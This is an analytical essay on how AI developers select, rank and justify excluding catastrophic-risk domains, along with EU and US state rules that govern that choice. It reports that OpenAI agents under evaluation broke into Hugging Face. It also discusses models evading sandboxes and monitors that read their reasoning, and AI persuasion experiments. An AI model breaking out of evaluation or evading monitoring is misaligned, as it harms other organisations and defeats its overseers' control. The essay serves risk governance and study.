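The results also depend on what "catastrophic" means. The survey's examples were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The first two work out to $100,000 per death, compared with $10 million per death in xAI's August 2025 threshold. A financial disaster therefore qualifies much more easily than a deadly one, which may help explain why environmental harm and inequality were among the five risks that stayed above 10% even with practical mitigations. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level.

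The survey's categories limit its use to developers more than its scores do. Biological weapons and cyberattacks share one category, so the scores don't show which to test for first. The categories also overlap, since a bioweapon made with AI's help would fit under "dangerous capabilities" too. The survey is more useful for spotting gaps in what developers monitor. Experts rated power centralization about as highly as weapons, yet none of the twelve developers on METR's list has made it a risk domain.

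### Letting outsiders check the choice

The argument for publishing estimates has three premises: outsiders cannot check a developer's choice if the developer hides what went into it, published estimates let outsiders see if the developer later weakens its standards, and developers can produce estimates that are good enough to use.

Outsiders can check published risk scores and models for mistakes. Anyone can discover that NVIDIA's 49 is impossible, or that the fall in espionage risk in SaferAI's models comes partly from the narrow ranges of simulated experts. A reader who saw only the espionage result might have concluded that AI reduces the risk of espionage. Outsiders can't check for such mistakes in the reasoning behind Google DeepMind's statement that severe risks "may be most likely" in its four domains. They can build their own risk models, as SaferAI did, but these can only show whether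 a developer's list is reasonable, not whether the developer had good reasons for it.

However, people may misread the scores a company publishes. In the Delphi study, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A journalist could easily treat those risks as independent and calculate that the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because the catastrophes are probably correlated and they never asked about the combined chance. They also describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. A developer that published a one-in-a-thousand chance of its own product causing a massacre could expect headlines to leave out such caveats.

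Ranges help because an estimate such as "between 0.001% and 1% a year" makes the company's uncertainty clear. The developer should also state the period, attacker, safeguards and baseline for each estimate. Qualitative scores can also be misunderstood, even though they look safer. One reader may take Cohere's "low" to mean 1% and another may take it to mean one in a million, without either realizing that they disagree. A company that prefers words should define them, for example by saying that "low" means less than 1% a year.

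### Making later weakening visible

Stelling and colleagues found that some developers' commitments became weaker or less specific in later versions without a clear justification. When a company doesn't log its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. They could compare the new version with a risk tolerance stated in advance, but all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining one.

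A published ranking would serve the same purpose for the choice of domains. When OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks off its tracked list in April 2025, outsiders could not tell whether its estimate of the danger had fallen or only its rules had changed. If OpenAI had already published an estimate, it would have had to revise the number or explain why the same number now mattered less. A developer could still cheat by lowering its estimate first and dropping the domain a year later, but outsiders would see both steps.

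Publishing a complete risk model can help attackers, because it shows which steps of an attack are hardest and where AI helps most. The danger depends on the domain. In SaferAI's cyber models, AI appears to help most with getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage, and those categories are too broad to teach a hacker anything. A list of the steps where novices get stuck when making a pathogen would be far more useful to someone planning an attack.

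The developer can redact the steps of the scenario and still publish its outline, its severity and probability ranges, and its priority ranking. The ranking reveals very little, since almost every company's framework already lists biological weapons as a concern.

Liability is harder to deal with. If a company releases a model despite estimating that it has a small yearly chance of contributing to mass deaths, and the deaths occur, the victims' lawyers will quote the estimate. Stelling and colleagues mention that a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. A mistaken estimate need not be a violation, since an estimate isn't a promise, but cautious lawyers will still advise the company to write less. The worst outcome would be that staff stop making honest estimates, or lower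 them because they know the public will read them.

Confidential review would reduce both problems. Outside experts would see the full risk models and publish only a judgement on whether the order of priority follows from the estimates. The public would have to trust these experts, which is difficult if the developer picks and pays them. The experts would also need to see the previous year's estimates to notice any weakening. Anthropic's Risk Reports could combine redaction with outside review if they covered the choice of domains.

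### Whether the estimates are good enough

This is the weakest part of the argument. SaferAI's own team doesn't want anyone to base decisions on its exact numbers, even though they are for cyber, the domain with the best data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, still lists as open questions how to structure a risk model, how finely to divide it, how to combine evidence with expert opinion and how to validate the result. Scoring also takes a lot of specialists' time. Nine busy specialists produced a human estimate for one scenario, and a developer would need estimates for dozens.

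But inaccurate estimates can still put risks in the right order. If one scenario would kill 100 to 1,000 people a year on average and another 2 to 20, the first ranks higher wherever the true figures fall in those ranges. Errors that affect every scenario equally, such as making all the estimates ten times too low, don't change the order either. The order can be wrong when errors affect some scenarios more than others. For example, SaferAI's simulated experts gave much lower figures than humans for quantities but not for probabilities, so a ranking based on their estimates could place a scenario too low if AI's main effect in it is to increase the number of attacks.

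When the ranges for two risks overlap, the developer should report a tie. It can then explain how it broke the tie, for example because one harm is irreversible or because it has a better test for the other. Outsiders would learn more from seeing ten scenarios sorted into three groups than they can from any developer's current framework. The developer has to decide what its testers work on, so it acts on some order however uncertain its estimates are. It should be willing to revise that order, but uncertainty doesn't justify keeping it private.

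People who audit online platforms for risks to users and society have a similar problem. According to one view in that field, calculating such probabilities is not useful, and auditors serve readers better by giving each risk a priority label and explaining the reasons for it. Labels take little effort to assign, and critics often need the reasons most. Google DeepMind's few sentences on why a stolen cyber model would matter less than a stolen AI-research model are easier to challenge than a bare score of 49 would be.

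Labels are more likely to work for platforms, though, where many harms happen every day and auditors can correct a bad label from experience. Labels also stop helping when the reasons behind them conflict. If biological attacks are more severe and cyberattacks are more likely, a developer can label both "high priority" and give good reasons for each, but readers still won't know which one gets the next team of testers. They would need to know roughly how much more severe one is and how much more likely the other is. A developer could therefore begin with labels and reasons for all its domains, and estimate ranges for severity and likelihood only in domains that compete for the same staff.

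## Justifying what is left out

A list of monitored domains doesn't show why others are missing. The company may have judged a missing risk too unlikely or too mild, had no way to measure it, or never thought of it. Critics need to know which reason applies because each calls for a different response. A new forecast could change a judgement about likelihood, and a new test could make a risk measurable, but if nobody considered the risk, someone only has to raise it.

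No company can explain every risk it leaves out, because people can imagine endless harms. But it should explain leaving out a risk that researchers treat as major, that its competitors monitor, or that it used to monitor itself. OpenAI should therefore explain why it left out persuasion, which meets all three conditions.

### A standard for exclusions

Stelling and colleagues set out what would count as a justified exclusion. They start from the domains that the research literature treats as the main ones: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, manipulation and loss of control. A developer meets their standard if it covers all of these and breaks loss of control down into parts, such as autonomous replication and deception. If it leaves a domain out, it has to support that decision with at least one of the following:

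- academic literature or a scientific consensus
- its own threat modelling, shown openly
- validation by named groups of outside experts, with their reasons

A developer earns further credit if it names the domains it might add later and says exactly what each would have to satisfy.

OpenAI scores 50% on this standard, Anthropic and G42 score 25%, Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere score 10%, and the other five companies score 0%. OpenAI's Research Categories fit the part of the standard about naming domains that might move up in priority, but Stelling and colleagues criticize the company for publishing its criteria without explaining how the excluded risks fail them.

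Some of these scores should be read with caution. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework. Google DeepMind's 10% is puzzling because the same assessment describes it as the only company to cover all four domains and praises it for subdividing loss of control, so it would seem to have little left to justify. Either the assessors wanted a finer breakdown or the two judgements are inconsistent. The five zeros are still hard to dispute, since readers can check those frameworks for a reason for leaving risks out.

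### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy. It graded models by the kind of human persuader they could replace at almost no cost, from the writer of a bad article to someone who could sway a whole country. OpenAI feared that a model at the highest risk level could be a "powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

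In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it already prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views and investigates misuse such as influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and pointed to its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. It added that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", given the framework's definition of severe harm.

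OpenAI seems to have left out persuasion because it didn't consider the risk severe enough. But its definition of a severe risk had hardly changed since 2023, when it defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people, and listed persuasion as one. OpenAI must have changed its view of persuasion or begun to apply the definition more strictly, and it hasn't explained which.

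The units used to measure severity also affect which risks are left out. OpenAI's severity bar counts deaths, grave injuries and dollars, so if a manipulation campaign decided a national election and nobody died, the harm could register as close to zero. People may disagree about how bad that outcome is, but using these units lets a developer leave it out without having to argue that it is less severe.

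The blogger thezvi objected that persuasion had not even become a Research Category. He accepted that many aspects of the problem need a response from society, but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

### Why Google DeepMind added manipulation

Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite. The new threshold that Flynn and colleagues announced in September 2025 applies to models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, where this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company said that the threshold "builds on and operationalizes" its earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people. In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a representative added that the company had developed new evaluations involving human participants.

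These reasons mostly concern measurement. Google DeepMind had learned enough about manipulation to write a threshold and test for it, but didn't claim to have found that it was more dangerous than previously thought. It kept manipulation as a domain when it revised the framework in April 2026.

### Critics and defenders

For the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to OpenAI's decision to give persuasion a lower priority. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution, said that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion could be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies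 lowering the priority of a risk just as their systems came closer to posing it.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral. He thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules, and noted that AI's persuasive power in politics was "still a contested issue".

The best defence came from a safety researcher outside OpenAI who asked to remain anonymous. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than a chemical attack. He has a point about ambiguity. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, and a test of persuasive skill alone wouldn't distinguish those conversations from propaganda.

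### New evidence on persuasion

The evidence about what models can do is now much better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something non-political.

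The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than they did. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and studying its methods, the AI still won by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When limited to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. The quantity of claims mattered more than their accuracy, and people were very poor at telling when their partner was making things up.

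The AI could also get people to act. In a test with real money, it raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the shift in opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

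The levels that OpenAI abandoned provide a useful scale for these results.

| Level in 2023 | As persuasive as | Result in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Typical human writing, or a conversation with a typical person | Exceeded: the AI beat ordinary crowd workers by 8.2 points |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Not tested: the AI beat debaters and canvassers, who don't sway countries |
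| Critical | Someone who can get almost anyone to act against their own interests | Not shown: 48% of people who had opposed a policy ended up supporting it |

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model rated Medium, but could release one rated High only if safeguards brought the risk down. So these results alone would not have stopped a release, but they would have given OpenAI good reason to check whether its models had reached High.

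The risk also depends on how many people a campaign reaches, not only on how persuasive it is. If a campaign gets one voter in a hundred into a conversation like these, the shift in average opinion across the electorate is 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points some months later. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise say that reach usually varies far more than persuasiveness, and they acknowledge that it is hard to get people into 14-minute conversations without paying them.

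However, the companies that build chatbots already reach hundreds of millions of people every week, and some of those conversations are about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt a political contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for. OpenAI's reliance on usage rules does little about this. The rules restrain customers, and misuse investigations are aimed at customers who break them, so neither would reveal a slant in the model itself.

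### What the two companies disagree about

Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI has published a probability for manipulation, so we can't tell whether Google DeepMind considers it likelier than OpenAI does. OpenAI may not have an estimate. In its later regulatory document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that it estimates the severity and probability of CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but is still at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation. A low probability estimate is therefore unlikely to be the reason it dropped persuasion in 2025.

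OpenAI and Google DeepMind may disagree somewhat about severity. Even Google DeepMind thinks society has workable defences against manipulation, so both companies could agree that most of it is not catastrophic. But OpenAI's rules require only one plausible scenario that reaches the severity threshold, and a campaign that persuaded people to refuse a vaccine during a deadly epidemic could kill thousands. OpenAI could reply that others would have time to counter the campaign, so the harm would be neither immediate nor beyond remedy. OpenAI has not made this argument, though it would be a reasonable one.

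Google DeepMind and OpenAI differ most clearly on what a framework is for. Both call the study of manipulation "nascent", but Google DeepMind still included the risk in its framework and began to measure it. OpenAI left it out. It uses its framework mainly for risks where a test before release can trigger safeguards, and it thinks monitoring after release works better against influence operations.

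On that view, OpenAI had a defensible reason to stop tracking persuasion. The new experiments weaken the claim that nobody can test for it in advance, but they measure shifts in opinion, and nobody knows how well those predict severe harm. OpenAI's decision not to make persuasion a Research Category is much harder to defend, because the company created those categories for risks that need better threat models and tests, and manipulation needs both.

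### Cohere's argument from immature research

Cohere is unusual in explaining why it leaves some risks out. According to Stelling and colleagues, it excludes radiological and nuclear risks, as well as autonomy and self-replication, because studies of how likely these capabilities are to arise and cause real harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Cohere adds that the studies often lack clear threat models or developed empirical methods.

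To get from there to "we will not monitor this", the argument needs two more steps:

1. Studies of the likelihood of these harms are immature.
2. Without mature studies, a developer cannot estimate the likelihood.
3. A framework should cover only risks whose likelihood the developer can estimate.

The first step was fair in 2025. The second is too strong, since a developer can ask experts for an estimate with a wide range, as SaferAI did for cyberattacks. The third would remove the risks that most frameworks cover, since there are few or no past cases of loss of control or biological attacks to count.

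The third step also gets the value of monitoring backwards in some cases. Suppose two scenarios would each kill 100,000 people. Experts have studied the first thoroughly and agree that its probability is 0.1% a year. They know little about the second, and think there is a 90% chance that it can't happen and a 10% chance that its probability is 1% a year. Each scenario has an expected death toll of 100 people a year. A good test would barely change the estimate for the first, but for the second it would show either that the company could stop worrying or that the expected toll was ten times as high.

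This reply assumes that a good test exists, but Cohere's complaint is partly that nobody has worked out what to test. A company that ran meaningless evaluations for every speculative danger would waste money and might falsely reassure people. Uncertainty justifies monitoring a risk only when there is a credible pathway to harm and some observation would make that pathway look more or less likely. When there is a credible pathway but no useful observation yet, research is the better response. A company that can't afford the research can at least commit to reviewing what others find.

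Cohere could have used stronger arguments. For nuclear weapons, it could have said that fissile material is hard to get, as OpenAI does. For autonomy, it could have compared its models with more capable ones and argued that its own add little to the danger. Outsiders could check either claim and notice when it stopped being true, whereas a company can keep calling the studies immature for as long as it finds them unconvincing.

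### A real incident as a test of priorities

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The incident lets us compare a developer's published priorities with a real event.

OpenAI's 2025 framework made cybersecurity a Tracked Category but left long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as Research Categories. OpenAI said that its threat models for long-range autonomy were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny it gives tracked risks. Its agents attacked another company 15 months later, which at first sight suggests that OpenAI gave autonomy too low a priority.

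But OpenAI did warn in the same framework that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitoring. However, its safeguards against misalignment at the High cyber level applied before large-scale internal deployment, and a test run doesn't clearly count as such a deployment. The gap may therefore have been in where the safeguards applied rather than in the list of domains.

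A single event can be strong evidence against a very low estimate. Suppose two analysts you found equally credible had put the chance of such a break-in at 1% and 20% a year. If one then happens within the year, the odds become 20 to 1 in favour of the higher estimate. The break-in also counts against the claim that the threat model is too immature, because investigators can now trace a real sequence of events instead of imagining one.

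The break-in cannot show that OpenAI's order of priority was wrong. OpenAI chose its domains to cover harms that reach a severity threshold, and the harm from the break-in fell below it. If a company ranks biology above autonomy because biological harms would be more severe, it can expect to see more autonomy incidents than biological ones.

The incident is still relevant to graver scenarios because a catastrophic attack by autonomous agents would probably include some of the same early steps. The incident makes those steps look more likely, but provides little information about whether agents could carry out later ones, such as disabling a hospital or a power grid and keeping it disabled.

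The incident is better evidence about a different ranking, that of which activities to monitor first. In August OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on major training runs. It considered these the highest-risk activities because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools, and the incident began in an evaluation, which belonged to neither priority group. For models at or above a certain capability level, the company now requires monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs that involve tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which helps explain why a company would want to monitor only some activities.

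This ranking was easier to test than the ranking of domains because it compared activities within one company over a short period, and because OpenAI explained it, though only after the event. For the ranking of domains, OpenAI never published a probability for long-range autonomy, so nobody outside the company can say whether the break-in should have surprised it or how much its estimate should have risen.

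### Risks nobody has listed

A company can explain why it left out a risk only if it knows the risk exists. Stelling and colleagues also looked for commitments to search for unknown risks before release, and all twelve developers scored between 0% and 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that their testers might come across new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a process designed to find them.

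In 2023 OpenAI wrote that its list of tracked risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and committed to a continuous search for "unknown unknowns", drawing on new research and on misuse it observed. Its 2025 framework provides for periodic reviews of its risk categories but has no section on unknown unknowns, and it scores zero for this kind of search.

Stelling and colleagues have open-ended red teaming in mind for this search. Testers in ordinary red teaming try to make a model do something from a list of known harms, while testers in open-ended red teaming explore what the model can do and ask how anyone could use a surprising ability to cause serious harm. They might find an entirely new risk domain, or a change that makes a known risk worse. For example, a model that can take in much longer documents may learn unfamiliar tasks from them, which could change what an attacker can do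 with it.

Under the standard, a developer would run this search before release, using both its own staff and an outside team. It would state how much time, money and access the testers get, what expertise they have, and why that is enough. It would then have to use what they find. For example, if testers saw a model pursuing subgoals nobody had given it, the developer would probably need to revise several risk models, because that behaviour could matter in both cyberattacks and loss of control. No developer scores above 10% on feeding such findings back into its risk models.

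Companies do somewhat better at looking for new risks after release. Meta scores 63% on this, far ahead of the rest. Monitoring real use helps because millions of users will try things that no test team would think of. But it finds a risk only after people are exposed to it, which is too late for the irreversible harms that frameworks exist to prevent.

Developers can estimate how many risks they have missed with a method that ecologists use to count animals. This partly answers a sceptic who says that nobody can search for something without knowing what it is, and that a search that finds nothing proves nothing. Suppose two teams examine the same model separately. One finds 12 new risks, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every risk was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so they have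 missed about four. The true number is probably higher, because some risks are much harder to spot than others. Two teams with similar training would also tend to miss the same risks, so a developer would learn more if the outside team included people from other fields.

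## What the law requires of the choice

Developers are no longer entirely free to decide which risks to leave out. Every signatory to the European Union's code of practice must assess four specified risks. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that define catastrophic risk and make the largest developers publish how they manage it. Neither the European code nor the Californian law requires a developer to rank its risks.

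### Four compulsory risks in Europe

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives them one way to meet those duties. The European Commission calls the code voluntary but says that signing it means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta was not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026.

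The rules on choosing risks are in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. The chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

For each such model, a signatory must assess four specified risks:

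- CBRN attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers

A signatory has to assess all four even if it thinks one is improbable or hard to measure. Cohere, for example, leaves nuclear risks and autonomy out of its framework because it considers the research immature. If it releases a model that counts as having systemic risk, it will still have to assess nuclear risks and loss of control. The code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that lack the data for a complete assessment, which is almost the opposite of Cohere's reasoning.

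The signatory must then look for further risks by listing candidates under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on research, on incidents and near misses with its own and similar models, and on information from the AI Office, the Commission body that deals with signatories. It then examines the nature and sources of each candidate. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Speed, irreversibility and the ability of a few people to cause great harm also count in favour of including a risk, but the criteria set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage in euros.

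This search could add domains that no developer monitors now. One of the code's examples is concentration of power, which the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated about as severe as weapons and cyberattacks. A signatory must consider this risk when compiling the list, but may conclude that its model poses no such systemic risk.

### Estimates without a ranking

A signatory develops harm scenarios for every risk it identifies, but their number and level of detail only have to be "appropriate". It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, a single word such as "moderate", or a pair of labels such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the assessment until the risk is acceptable.

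A company could rate both cyber offence and CBRN "critical" and never say which comes first, but some of its other duties are difficult to carry out without comparing risks. It should scrutinise each risk in proportion to that risk's size, and it has to show that each risk and the overall systemic risk from the model are acceptable. Ratings such as "moderate" and "unlikely but high" can't be added together, so a company needs a common scale to assess the overall risk properly.

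The code is stricter about thresholds. For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It can use other criteria for risks it identifies on its own. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached, and explain its assumptions. These forecasts would help a company set priorities, since a cyber tier it expects to reach in three months needs attention sooner than a biological tier two years away.

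The AI Office sees most of this material. It receives the full framework and, for each model, a report that includes the risk estimates and compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. That comes close to showing residual and unmitigated risk side by side. The company can redact the report only where national security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary, without sensitive commercial information, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

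The AI Office can therefore check a developer's reasoning much better than outsiders can, and unlike an auditor whom the developer picks and pays, it has no commercial reason to be lenient. But it may not have enough staff. When the code came out, the experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and complained that nobody there was responsible for tracking developments at the frontier.

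### California's definition of catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

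- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude some harms that the European code includes, as four invented scenarios illustrate.

| Scenario | California | EU code |
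|---|---|---|
| A model gives a novice expert-level help with a nerve agent, and 60 people die | Included | Included as CBRN |
| Criminals direct a model step by step in an attack on hospital computers, and 200 patients die | Apparently excluded, because people supervise the attack | Included as cyber offence |
| An AI agent carries out the same attack with nobody supervising it | Included | Included as cyber offence, and perhaps as loss of control |
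| Campaigners use a model to swing a national election, and nobody dies | Excluded | Included as harmful manipulation |

The strangest result is in the second row. Most developers design their cyber thresholds mainly around hackers who use AI as a tool, yet California's definition covers a cyberattack only when the model acts more or less alone.

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". So a developer can't dismiss a danger just because a rival's chatbot already provides the same information. OpenAI's use of 2021 as a baseline has much the same effect.

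An earlier version of the bill, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, set the numerical threshold at more than 100 people. The final text uses 50 and gives no reason for that number.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. They include how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, how it uses third parties to assess risks, and how it manages risks from its internal use of models. The topics don't include the probability of a scenario, the order of priority among risks or the reasons for leaving a risk out. The law doesn't expressly require a threshold for each kind of harm it lists, although a framework that ignored one of those harms would be hard to defend.

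A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Dropping a risk domain would presumably count as a material change. This requirement makes it harder for a developer to weaken its framework quietly, but the law sets no standard for how good the justification must be.

California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or doesn't follow its own framework. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. For any company subject to the penalty, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks, because they can be penalized for breaking the commitments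 they make there.

The rule against misleading statements exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A company that published an honest estimate of a one-in-a-thousand risk would not face a penalty under this rule merely because the disaster happened. Victims could still quote the estimate in their own lawsuits, but the exemption weakens the legal argument for not publishing one.

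### Outside review in New York and Illinois

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the three state laws as nearly identical, so the New York and Illinois laws add little to the requirements for choosing risks, though they could add more to outside review of that choice.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services power to make rules. The law firm Davis Polk notes that frameworks must explain how a developer sets its catastrophic-risk thresholds. If its power extends that far, the office could require developers to include the estimates behind those thresholds in their frameworks, which would bring them closer to publishing a ranking of risks.

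Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, is the only one of the three laws to require independent audits. Large developers must commission them every year from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Lawyers describe the scope of these audits differently. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, but examines the model's risks and the measures against them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

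An auditor who checks only compliance could confirm that a company had described its thresholds, but would have little basis for objecting that it had tested for the wrong danger first. An auditor who also examined the risks themselves might notice that the company had overlooked a serious one. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, reports that developers must publish a redacted copy of the audit report, so outsiders will at least learn which kind of audit was done.

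### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 covers the risks the company chose itself, while its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers the risks it must address by law. The second document applies to models that meet the legal definitions, and is both OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary of the framework that the European code requires. The Preparedness Framework governs OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, including where that goes beyond the law, and OpenAI says it "remains the foundation".

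California can penalise a developer for breaking its official framework. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework, the state would probably not penalise it unless OpenAI had also made misleading statements about the promise.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Three tiers |
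| Nuclear and radiological | Research Category | Part of CBRN, but the upper two tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Autonomy and evading oversight | Research Categories | Three tiers under loss of control, which OpenAI calls exploratory |
| Manipulation | Not included | Included, but with no description of any tier |

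The legal list seems to have had its largest effect on the treatment of loss of control. In the newer document, a model reaches the second tier if it matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for such abilities.

Manipulation has gained much less. OpenAI now defines it as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples, but calls its approach "exploratory" and still has no settled way to assess the risk. The European code requires signatories to evaluate the model for each identified risk, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and define measurable tiers for all four specified risks. OpenAI's public document does not meet the last two requirements for manipulation, but it is only a summary, and the version the AI Office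 receives may contain more.

OpenAI's explanation for having no estimate, that its work is at an early stage, is weak because an estimate as rough as "unlikely" and "high" would satisfy the code. Defining a measurable tier is harder, but OpenAI could start from its own 2023 persuasion levels and the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### A legal list or the developer's own ranking

The main advantage of a legal list is that it stops companies from leaving out risks when it suits them. A company that makes money from engaging chatbots has a motive to decide that manipulation is unimportant, and outsiders can't tell whether that motive affected its judgement. If manipulation is on a compulsory list, the company has to say how it is addressing the risk. OpenAI's few sentences on manipulation lack detail, but critics can point to exactly what is missing.

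A common list also makes companies easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute (2025) has compared developers' practices side by side, using individual measures in the European code. California's legislators cited inconsistent reporting as a reason for SB 53, arguing that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reports.

A company may satisfy a list in name only, and identical headings don't make the contents comparable. Labels such as "moderate" and "critical" are as ambiguous as Cohere's "low" unless the companies define them. These are fair criticisms of the European code, but they are reasons to require common units and definitions, not to let each company choose its own domains. Illinois will require risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which will make them easier to collect, but they still won't be comparable if their terms are undefined.

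The argument for letting a developer rank risks itself starts with what it knows about its models. Its staff see test results months before anyone else and see how customers try to misuse the product. They may notice a dangerous ability that no legislator has thought of. This is a good reason to let developers add risks to a legal list and decide which to test first, but a much weaker reason to let them remove risks. A developer's special knowledge is mostly about what its model can do, while governments often know more about how many people want to carry out an attack and how well the defences would work.

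Developers can also revise their priorities faster than legal rules change. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.4 between February and July 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the European code suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. California's Department of Technology must review each year which models and developers SB 53 should cover, but that review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so nobody is required to check regularly whether the listed harms are out of date. This is a weakness of the Californian law. An outdated list matters less under the European code, because signatories must search for further risks themselves.

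But a company that can add a risk quickly can also drop one quickly, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Broad risk domains change much more slowly than models do. The four specified risks in the European code closely match the domains that OpenAI tracked in 2023. OpenAI later narrowed or dropped three of the four, including autonomy, which then played a part in the break-in at Hugging Face. A list fixed in 2023 would have held up rather well in this case.

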